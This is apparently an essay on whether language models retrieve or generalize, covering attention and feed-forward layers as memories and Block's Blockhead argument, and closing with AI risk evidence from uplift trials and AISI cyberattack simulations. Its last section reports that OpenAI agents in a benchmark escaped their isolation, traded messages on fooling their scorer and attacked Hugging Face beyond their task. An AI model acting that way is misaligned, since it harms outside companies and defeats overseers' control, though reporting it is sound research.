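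Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query is (0.8, 0.2). The overlaps are 0.8 and 0.2. If β = 10, the weights are 0.998 and 0.002, so one step returns (0.998, 0.002), almost exactly the first pattern. If β = 1/√2, or about 0.71, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, so one step returns (0.60, 0.40), a blend of both patterns.

A transformer's attention layer, the part that mixes in information from other tokens, carries out a step of this form. *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) notes that setting β = 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, gives standard attention. The second case above is standard attention with d = 2. In a transformer, learned weights first turn each token into a "key" for matching and a "value" to return, so what the layer returns can differ from what it matches.

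Attention is a kind of retrieval, but the patterns it retrieves come from the text the model is processing. Suppose a prompt states that Mirelle lives in Vostrane and Tobrin lives in Quell, and then asks where Mirelle lives. The model computes the keys and values from these words, including names that nobody may have used before. If the user changes "Vostrane" to "Harn", the stored patterns change too, without any new training. The training text affects how attention matches tokens, but attention can't pull a sentence out of the corpus.

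### Feed-forward layers as stored pairs

A large share of a transformer's weights belong to feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues pointed out that such a layer also has the form of a memory. Leaving out constants, we can write it as

FF(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + … .

The layer compares the input x with each key kᵢ. A simple function f, which is often zero for negative numbers, turns each match into a strength, and the layer adds up the values vᵢ, each multiplied by its strength. Unlike in attention, the keys and values here are weights learned in training. Geva and colleagues proposed that each key responds to particular patterns in the text and that its value raises the probability of the tokens that tend to follow them. One key might respond to phrases about the location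 of the Eiffel Tower, with a value that makes "Paris" more likely.

Researchers can often make sense of these pairs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them favorably with features that separate programs extract from a model. But the formula alone doesn't show that a layer stores facts, since any network with one hidden layer has this form, including the one Lin trained on clock arithmetic, whose keys are waves.

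A small part of the network that Courtois and colleagues designed shows how such a memory can take part in a computation. For two inputs u and v that are each 0 or 1, it calculates

max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u).

The first key responds only to the pair (1, 0) and the second only to (0, 1), and both have the value 1. Together they form a two-entry lookup table that returns 1 when the inputs differ. The network applies the table to neighboring pairs, then to pairs of the results, and so on. After seven rounds it has determined whether the number of ones among 128 inputs is odd. The same two entries work for all of the about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations of inputs.

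### Storing facts that no rule can produce

A model has to store some facts, such as where a particular person was born, because no procedure would let it derive them. Researchers have worked out in detail how a transformer could store them.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction by Bietti and colleagues in which one matrix stores word-pair statistics. For every word v and possible next word u, the matrix contains the logarithm of the probability that u follows v, attached to the vectors for both words. If the vectors are nearly perpendicular, multiplying the matrix by the vector for "the" retrieves almost only the entries for "the". In effect, the matrix holds the table of word pairs that an n-gram model with one word of context would use.

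Facts such as "Ada was born in London" have three parts: a subject, a relation and an answer. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a feed-forward layer that stores every such fact and can recover any part from the other two. The layer uses three hidden units for every combination of subject and answer, so 100 subjects and 100 possible answers take 30,000 units. Nichani and colleagues found a smaller design in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024). A one-layer transformer with fixed random vectors for the subjects can store every fact if its number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

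These constructions prove that a transformer can be a lookup table for facts, but not that training produces one. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations per subject, and let training adjust the subjects' vectors. Training produced something different from a lookup table. Each subject's vector became approximately a sum of the vectors for all its answers, and the feed-forward layer picked out the answer for the relation in the question.

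To test this, they froze the trained model, invented a new set of facts and gave each subject a new vector that combined its new answers. The feed-forward layer retrieved many of the new facts without retraining. A layer that had stored the old facts as key-value pairs could not have done this.

The facts are still stored, but in the subjects' vectors, and the total number of weights needed is similar. The layer that looked like the memory turned out to hold a general procedure for selecting an answer. When the researchers made the vectors too short to hold everything, about 80 percent of the errors were answers to a different question about the right subject. For example, a model might name the city where someone works when asked where she was born.

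The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict an answer's first token from a model's internal vector for the subject. On facts that three models with 1 to 14 billion weights already got right, the classifiers were correct 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. This shows that a linear classifier can often read the answer from the vector, but the researchers didn't test whether the models themselves retrieve answers this way.

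The theory also covers chained questions, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" A model that answers immediately needs either a very wide lookup layer or subject vectors large enough to hold every possible chain. With 10 relations and three links, there are 1,000 chains per subject. A model that can write down the intermediate names only has to store single facts, because it can look up the wife, write her name and then look up her mother. Each step retrieves a stored fact, but the model may never have stored the final answer.

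### What the sums over examples leave open

Domingos's formula assigns each training example a definite contribution to an answer. Like the influence estimates of Ruis and colleagues, this helps trace where an ability came from. But a large term in the sum doesn't mean that the model copied that example, because an example can contribute a great deal by teaching a method, as Ruis and colleagues found with their slope questions.

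Reinforcement learning also makes it less clear what counts as an "example", because a reasoning model trains partly on its own attempts. If the theorem extended to this kind of training, many terms in the sum would refer to text the model had written. A model that "remembers" its own successful proof attempts is not repeating something a person published.

Researchers don't yet know which inputs a large language model treats as similar. Lin began to study this in Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million weights. On passages from children's stories, the strongest patterns in the model's similarity measure matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the patterns found by a standard analysis of its activations did. Grammar is a more abstract kind of similarity than shared words, but it wouldn't help a model much with a new proof. Gemma-3-270M is also very small.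 Even for a model with 100 million weights, the full kernel is too large to compute directly, so Lin had to approximate the main patterns in Gemma's.

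## Does the Blockhead argument apply to language models?

Critics who think language models retrieve their answers usually conclude that the models aren't intelligent. But people retrieve answers too, so retrieval alone doesn't show a lack of intelligence. The best-known argument that could support the critics' conclusion comes from Block's 1981 paper describing his conversation machine, Blockhead, though his own conclusion was narrower than the one they need.

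### What Block set out to refute

Block was attacking the view that intelligence is a matter of behavior. In its simplest version, a machine is intelligent if it passes Turing's test, and he thinks this relies too much on the judge. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

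Block therefore gives his opponents a better definition, the "neo-Turing Test conception", on which intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He removes the judge and lets them assume that somebody can say what makes a reply sensible. He requires only the capacity because a paralyzed person, or a clever person who plays dumb, has it without showing it. The usual objections to behaviorism don't refute this definition. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

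Blockhead is supposed to be that perfect pretender. Block compares it with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions. Blockhead's programmers never hear them, so the capacity to answer belongs to the machine.

Block concludes that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. His psychologism doesn't require intelligent beings to think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. Calling them unintelligent for that reason, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism". Psychologism commits him only to the claim that at least one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as intelligent. A language model could therefore work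 in an inhuman way without failing by Block's standard.

### The argument critics need

Block's conclusion isn't about any machine that exists. To apply it to language models, a critic needs something like this:

1. A system that only retrieves stored responses is not intelligent.
2. Language models only retrieve stored responses.
3. So language models are not intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. "Intelligent" here means what Block meant by it, able to think or reason at all, not brighter than someone else. Both premises need the word "only", because most adults retrieve 7 × 8 from memory and nobody takes that as a sign that they can't think.

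One shortcut to the premise about language models starts from the fact that a large enough lookup table can represent any computer with limited memory. A listener made this point in a comment on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast interview with Block in January 2026. It is true of language models as well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, a table of about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows, each giving the probabilities of the next token, would match a model's predictions exactly.

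But the table would match only the model's behavior. To infer that the model also works like a table, we would have to assume that systems with the same behavior have the same inner processes, and Blockhead is a counterexample to that assumption. The same inference would also lead us to conclude, wrongly, that Aunt Bertha works like a table, since a table could in principle match everything she would say in an hour.

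### Do language models only retrieve?

If "stored responses" means complete replies, the premise about language models is false. Their weights have room for only a small fraction of the training text, and the models write a great deal that isn't in that text. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner give both reasons for saying that models are not literally Blockheads.

Two years earlier, Millière and Buckner had proposed treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis, an explanation to accept until evidence rules it out. They took the idea from animal research, where psychologists first try to explain clever-looking behavior by reflexes or simple conditioning. Lookup was worth taking seriously for good reasons. The training text contains hundreds of thousands of academic publications, and deep networks can memorize the answers to millions of examples with random labels, where there is no principle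 to learn. If GPT-4 could only look up memorized answers, they wrote, it would be a real-life Blockhead. They concluded that language models do more than this, because the models can flexibly blend patterns from their training text into new output.

A null hypothesis of this kind is easy to reject, though. A single answer that a model can't have looked up refutes the claim that it looks up every answer, but it doesn't show how the model produced any of the others.

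Critics can weaken the premise and say that models only interpolate between their training examples. In their survey, Millière and Buckner treat this as a much more serious challenge, because small changes to the wording or structure of a task can make a model's performance collapse. The altered planning problems and ciphers are examples of such changes, although reasoning models did better on them than earlier models.

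A system that interpolates doesn't only retrieve stored responses. It has to work out a reply that nobody stored, even if it works from stored examples, whereas somebody wrote each of Blockhead's replies for the exact conversation in which it appears. So a critic who weakens the second premise also has to change the first, to "a system that only interpolates is not intelligent". Our reaction to Blockhead gives us little reason to believe the new premise. The empiricist philosophers who explained much of human thought as recombination may have been wrong, but Blockhead doesn't refute them, because it only copies whole sentences.

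Block's paper does include a machine closer to what these critics have in mind. Blockhead performs perfectly, while real people misread sentences, get bored and ramble. Block suggests that a machine meant to do only as well as most people could combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. This hybrid would need far less storage than Blockhead and would be no smarter. If a language model is a very good hybrid of this kind, the critics are right about it, but they then have to say what the tricks are. Turning "my father" into a question about fathers is easy to recognize as a trick, but it is much harder to describe a trick that produces a correct new proof and isn't a method of proving things.

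The premise is also plausible for particular tasks. A model that recites the opening of a Harry Potter book is retrieving it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it retrieves the last digit and computes the sum. Something like Block's argument works well for the recitation, but it supports a smaller conclusion. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are no evidence either way about his intelligence. Similarly, we learn little about a model's ability from a high score on leaked test questions, including whether it could have solved the questions unaided.

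### Do representations rule out retrieval?

Yetman argues against the premise in a different way. He asks whether lookup and memorization drive all of a model's behavior or whether representations drive some of it. A representation is an internal stand-in for something, as a map is a stand-in for a city. He proposes four conditions that are enough, together, for a state R inside a system to represent a feature z:

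- R carries information about z.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables the system to behave robustly toward z, which means that small changes in the circumstances don't upset the behavior.
- R plays a causal role in producing that behavior.

"Information" has its mathematical sense:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where H(R) measures how uncertain R is and H(R | z) measures how uncertain it remains once we know z. Suppose a square on a board is equally likely to hold a black or a white disc, and R takes one value for black and another for white. Then H(R) is 1 bit, H(R | z) is 0, and R carries 1 bit about the disc.

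We need the other conditions because almost everything carries information about something. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink used at the factory that printed it. Someone who uses the map to find a street uses only the information about streets, so for that person it represents only the streets. Someone who uses it to mop up milk uses neither kind of information.

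Yetman concludes that representations drive language models' behavior in at least some cases. He leaves open whether the models have beliefs or understand anything.

His conditions don't clearly exclude Blockhead. Suppose the interrogator mentions a toothache. If the machine stores its conversations as a tree, the branch it reaches carries the information that there is a toothache. Later replies depend on that branch, and they stay sensible whatever the interrogator types. So the branch arguably meets all four conditions.

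Blockhead has no state that different conversations share. It has a separate branch for every conversation in which a toothache comes up, and editing one branch doesn't change the others. Othello-GPT, by contrast, uses the same internal board across different games, and editing a disc on that board changed the model's moves to match. Yetman says that a representation should give us one explanation of behavior across many conditions, instead of a different one for each. With that requirement, his account does distinguish Othello-GPT from Blockhead.

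Grammar provides a similar case in general language models. Millière and Buckner describe a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model then got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. A table of stored sentences would have no single piece of information about grammatical number to erase.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions from the main theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet each of them. In their view, a model's internal states carry information about the world and affect what it writes. These states support familiar kinds of reasoning, and their structure can mirror the structure of what they represent, as it does for colors and directions. They also arose through selection, because training kept the states that helped.

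They also reject the claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts can fully explain what models do. But a mind, as they define it, requires beliefs, desires and intentions as well as representations. To have these, a model would have to produce output stable enough that the best explanation is that it is pursuing a goal. They find the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive.

Goldstein and Levinstein contrast their approach with that of Cappelen and Dever, who argue that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Blockhead can do both, so an argument based on those abilities alone would imply that Blockhead also has beliefs and desires. Most philosophers would take that as a reason to reject the argument.

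### Critics who look at the process

Some critics don't think better performance could ever change their minds. Yetman puts Titus in this group, along with Bender and colleagues and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks. They hold that the way models succeed is incompatible with real thought. This is psychologism applied to language models, and it is a consistent position, even without the claim that models retrieve their answers. But it needs some account of what the models do internally and why that can't be thinking, so evidence about mechanisms can count against it even if test scores can't.

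Block partly agrees with the critics. He told Carroll that language models can state the rules of arithmetic but don't use them, a point he credits to Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker. He mentioned a model that treated 5.11 as larger than 5.9 because 11 is larger than 9, and models that, in unusual chess positions, let pieces other than knights jump over other pieces.

Mistakes like these show that a model didn't follow the right rule on that occasion, but not that it looked up the answer. A wrong rule explains the mistake about 5.11 at least as well, since anyone who compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers will make it every time. The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku partly supports Block, since Claude described the method taught in school but used another one. That other method was still a way of calculating. The general claim that the models of 2026 don't use rules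 is also hard to reconcile with long proofs in which a program has checked every step.

In the interview, Block said that Blockhead had refuted the Turing test and that something that is just a lookup table isn't conscious, but he didn't call language models Blockheads. He also said there is a good case that a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is reasoning. He thinks consciousness may be different because it may depend on the biological mechanisms that carry out the computations. His recent papers on AI, such as "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", are about consciousness, and no title on his list of publications mentions language models.

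### Is a system that only retrieves always unintelligent?

People wrote Blockhead's replies, while a language model acquires what it stores through training. This difference seems important because Block says that all the intelligence Blockhead shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. But Block says that if engineers built a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own however much the parents did to produce it.

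But a footnote in the paper shows that how the machine processes information matters more than who wrote its answers. Block imagines that a cosmic accident has produced the same machine, with nobody to credit for its puns. He says it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. By the same reasoning, it would be no more intelligent if a training algorithm had filled in the table. Learning can help a language model's case only if it produces something other than a table, as it did in the small network that learned to add on a circle. That network began by memorizing sums and ended with a procedure for computing them.

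The first premise seems right about a pure table, but Block is less helpful about systems that do a little more than look things up. He says that Blockhead's processing lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, and that this richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles. He admits that he can't say much more, but he doesn't need to, because he is only refuting a definition. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one. A critic of language models does need to say more, because the models lie somewhere between a table and a person, and the Blockhead example doesn't establish how much richness is enough.

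People can be partial Blockheads too. Suppose a student who doesn't understand Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes learns it by heart and recites it perfectly. The recitation is no better evidence of mathematical ability than Jones's chess is of chess ability. In Block's more extreme example, a man with an extraordinary memory holds a brilliant philosophical conversation by reciting lines that a team of philosophers wrote for him. Block points out that if the man wants to seem clever and believes that memorizing the lines will work, he is already thinking, and so he has a mind.

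The premise therefore needs the word "only". Without it, the argument would imply that neither the student nor any actor who has learned a part can think.

A mathematician who understands every step of the same proof may still recite it from memory, retrieving the words just as the student does. The difference shows when someone asks why Euclid adds 1 to the product of the primes, or whether the proof still works with 2 added instead. (It doesn't, because starting from the prime 2 alone gives 2 + 2 = 4, which has no new prime factor.) So a model's having stored an answer doesn't show that it could do nothing else with the problem.

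### What a good conversation can't show

Block's point that a sensible conversation doesn't reveal the process that produced it is the part of his argument that clearly applies to language models. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts out a dispute in which some people infer that the models think, some deny it, and others deny that the models have passed. If Block is right, even an undisputed pass wouldn't settle whether the models think.

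Behavior is still some evidence of how a machine works. No real computer could store Blockhead's table, so when a real machine talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up, we can be confident that it isn't Blockhead.

It doesn't follow that the machine is intelligent. Block considers this reply under another name. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to him in 1978 that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method whose resource demands don't grow exponentially with the length of the task. Blockhead fails that condition, and language models seem to meet it. Block answers that this definition is already a form of psychologism, because it places a condition on the inner process. He also thinks the condition is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, a compact version of Blockhead might qualify for a short test. If it has to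 avoid exponential growth altogether, people might not qualify.

Block then describes a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It could carry on for years by solving the same equations, without any table of conversations. Block says that when you do philosophy, the computer only calculates particle paths in a way that imitates you. He calls this machine "arguably" unintelligent and admits that his argument is incomplete. Many people who are sure that Blockhead is unintelligent will be less sure about this machine.

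The particle computer is in one way a better comparison for a language model than Blockhead, because pretraining also teaches a model to work out what a person would write next. A critic who gives up the claim that models retrieve stored answers could say that they calculate what a thinker would say without thinking. But a model may predict the next line of an argument by working through the argument, and Block now accepts that a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning arguably reasons. Whether a model does this depends on how it works internally.

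For this reason, Millière and Buckner recommend studying the mechanisms behind a model's performance as well as running carefully controlled tests, and they cite Grzankowski's 2024 paper in support. Tests alone can mislead because a model can succeed through a shortcut or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Studies of mechanisms have so far dealt mostly with small pieces of behavior, such as a sum, a verb ending or the name of a state capital, whereas Block's example was an hour of conversation.

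## What do these views predict about the risks of AI?

People who think language models only retrieve or recombine text often conclude that warnings about AI are exaggerated, while those who think the models generalize tend to take the warnings more seriously. Both conclusions depend on predictions about what the models will do, and trials and incidents from 2025 and 2026 test some of those predictions.

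### Predictions

If a model can only look up or recombine text, it should help someone planning a poisoning little more than a search engine would, because everything it could tell them is already on the web. It should fail at tasks unlike those in its training data. It should also have no goals of its own, since a table of stored text doesn't try to bring anything about. Any harm would come mainly from how people build and use the model. Readers would trust unchecked text, the text would repeat the prejudices of its sources, companies would exploit the workers who filter the data, and false pages would accumulate on the web.

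The prediction that a model that only retrieves would add little risk assumes that the material is already easy to find and combine. If it isn't, the model could greatly help someone who doesn't know where to look. Retrieval also creates other risks. A model that stores parts of its training data can reveal a stranger's phone number. If it refuses dangerous requests by matching them to stored examples, a dangerous request in unfamiliar words should get through. A system that fails on unfamiliar inputs is also a hazard wherever people rely on it, such as in a hospital.

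If models generalize, they may gain abilities that their training data doesn't demonstrate. A developer could delete every text about breaking into computers and still get a model that can do it, because the model has learned how programs and networks work. Searching the training data wouldn't reveal this ability, so the developer would have to test for it. Such models may also pursue objectives in new settings. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a result, and the model could keep pursuing that result in situations where the only way to reach it is one its developers would have forbidden.

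Generalization alone doesn't produce goals, though. A pocket calculator can do sums that nobody has typed before, but it doesn't pursue any objective. A system pursues an objective, in this sense, if it keeps changing its methods until it gets a certain result, whether or not it wants or is aware of anything.

### What the critics say

In 2021, Bender and colleagues warned about language models' environmental impact, their undocumented training data, and the harms caused by the text they produce. Models reproduce prejudices from their training data, which then reach readers and later models trained on the output. Fluent errors also mislead people. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

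One passage in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes close to the search engine prediction. It predicts that people will ask models for "dangerous knowledge", such as advice on tax avoidance. The answers wouldn't be credible, but people could use them as clues to what was in the training data and improve their own searches.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the 2021 paper replied in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said it did not address three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration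 of power in a few hands. They asked for laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products' output.

In November 2026, Bender likewise told El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* that people who predict catastrophe and people who promise utopia are telling the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and almost here. She called the story fiction that helps companies sell their products. Her co-author, Alex Hanna, told El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the algorithms behind these systems, considers their concerns less important because they affect fewer people. Hanna replied that those people are mostly poor or Black. In a podcast interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru says that warnings of catastrophe carry a coded message that the technology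 will bring utopia if the people giving the warnings control it, and an apocalypse if they don't.

Part of this argument is about motives, which can't settle whether the warnings are true, since people can profit from a true warning. Most of the harms the critics list are equally likely whether models retrieve or generalize. A model that reasons well can still repeat prejudices, and its developer can still exploit workers. The critics disagree with the people they call doomers mainly about whether very capable systems are fiction, and evidence about what models can do can help answer that question.

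### Why imitation can still do damage

A system that only imitates can be dangerous even if it has no goals or beliefs, because the damage it does depends on its output. Bender and colleagues give the example of an extremist group, which could fill a recruitment forum with generated posts so that visitors feel surrounded by people who agree with them and might join. They cite McGuffie and Newhouse, who showed that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist.

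A chatbot's words have an effect only when somebody reads them, but an agent can cause harm without fooling a reader because other software carries out its commands. If someone connected Block's particle computer, which calculates what a person would type, to a bank's payment system and had it imitate a thief, it could steal money whether or not it thinks. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* similarly argues that a model that forms plans and carries them out could cause harm without malice or a hidden agenda, because it is focused only on finishing its task.

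The argument has a limit, because imitating some harmful acts requires the ability to carry them out. Forum posts require only fluency, but breaking into a network requires commands that work. A model's lack of goals is therefore little reassurance compared with what a lack of ability would provide.

The remedy may also depend on whether a model is imitating a character or pursuing an objective. Changing the prompt might stop an imitation, because the model imitates whatever character the prompt suggests. But a model that has learned in training to reach a result would probably keep pursuing it under many different prompts, and try another method when the first one fails.

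### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

Biology provides the most direct test of whether a model helps more than a search engine. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no human guidance or instructions, and were not told which materials to use.

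The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), and the difference was not significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent.

This result is only weak evidence that models add little to a search engine, because very few people finished in either group. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about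 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 may have helped a little but probably didn't help enormously.

The result is also better evidence about laboratory work than about how the models produce their answers. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as keeping samples sterile or judging whether cells look healthy, are easier to demonstrate than to describe. A human expert who could only send text messages might not have raised the completion rate much either. But the models also often proposed incorrect genetic sequences and materials.

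Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with no manual work and up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models from roughly the same period were 4.16 times more accurate than novices who had only the internet. Experts had attempted four of the eight sets of problems with the internet but no models, and the novices with models beat them on three. The study had only 57 participants, only ten of whom answered the multiple-choice and written questions, and everyone knew which group they were in.

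This contradicts the prediction that models add little to a search engine, at least for problems on a screen. It doesn't show that the models reasoned. Two of the question sets were public, so the models may have seen some of the questions in training. Even on private questions, a system that had only stored a lot of specialist text might beat a search engine if it could find the right passage from a novice's clumsy description.

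The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the novices weren't using the models to their full ability. A wrongdoer who can leave the whole job to a model wouldn't have that problem, so it matters what models can do on their own.

### Simulated attacks on networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests this in computer networks it builds for the purpose. One simulates a company's network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the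 next best model.

Mythos Preview got stuck on a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version completed that one too, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also took over the whole company network in its best attempt.

Security manuals and forums describe many techniques for breaking into computers, so the models could have learned each technique from text. But a stored record of an attack on another network would contain the wrong addresses and passwords. To complete dozens of connected steps, a model has to adapt known methods to what it finds along the way. This result therefore favors generalization, although a defender of approximate retrieval could call the methods templates.

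AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the result isn't evidence about the model's goals. The simulations also had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI doesn't claim that the model could break into a well-defended system. Bender's account easily allows for a person directing a model to attack a company. In her El Español interview, she says that laws should address cybercrime, among other things, and that people need protection from other people who use AI.

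### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark in which each one had to exploit a flaw in a target program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the program that scored the agents. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that they joined even though they had recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their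 task.

The agents apparently wanted information about how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the hidden strings but held back because they expected the scorer to check how they got the strings. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

The incident is evidence that models can pursue a goal in a new setting, using methods that nobody chose for them. A defender of the parrot view could say that the agents were continuing a familiar kind of story, since the web is full of text about hackers, cheats and secret message boards. That might explain the tone of the messages, but it doesn't explain well why the methods worked. A real break-in requires the right commands for the company's systems, which a plausible story doesn't need to contain. The incident doesn't show that the agents had goals of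 their own, because their goal, a passing score, came from the test.

METR's evidence has gaps. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyze and left much of that work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The numbers are approximate, and the motives of the agents under investigation are harder to establish than their actions.

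Some critics would also object to calling this "reasoning" or saying that agents "wanted" something. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that such words encourage misplaced trust and hide the people responsible. We can follow their advice and say that OpenAI ran programs that exchanged text and executed commands, some of which attacked another company's computers. That wording makes OpenAI's responsibility clearer, but it doesn't make the attack any less serious.

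The table compares the record with the predictions.

| Result | If models only retrieve | If models generalize | Which view it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant benefit to novices in a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | Expected | Possible, if manual skill is the obstacle | Fits both |
| Large benefit to novices on computer-based problems (Zhang and colleagues) | Possible, if novices can't find the material themselves | Expected | Fits both, but contradicts "little more than a search engine" |
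| Models complete a 32-step simulated attack (AISI) | Unlikely without very flexible templates | Expected | Generalization |
| Agents attack a company to learn about their scorer (METR) | Unlikely | Possible, if training rewards results | Generalization |
| People trust biased or false text (Bender and colleagues) | Expected | Also expected | Fits both |

### Regulating a parrot

The parrot metaphor could affect safety even if nobody uses it in an argument. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* warns that people who know little about language models may underestimate the models if they think of them as parrots. These people would then be more vulnerable to the risks, and the public might demand less regulation. The paper offers no data on this, and Bender and Gebru, the best-known users of the phrase "stochastic parrots", are a counterexample because they have called for stricter regulation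 for years.

Bender and Inie worry about the opposite mistake, trusting AI too much. They cite a 2025 article that found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it and more likely to see it as magical. They think a deflating description protects people from relying on software they shouldn't trust. Both worries can be right, because the same person can trust a model's answers too much and underestimate what it can do. For example, someone might accept a chatbot's medical advice without checking it, but assume that the same model could never break into a hospital's network.

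The critics' proposals would cover much of what has gone wrong. If builders must answer for what their products do, as the 2023 statement demands, then OpenAI must answer for the attack on Hugging Face, however the agents work internally. But liability mostly applies after the damage. A legislator who thinks of the agents as parrots has little reason to require secure isolation during tests or a check of a model's hacking ability before release. The statement's other main demand, disclosure of training data, would show a regulator most of what a system could do if it only retrieved text, but much less if it generalizes.
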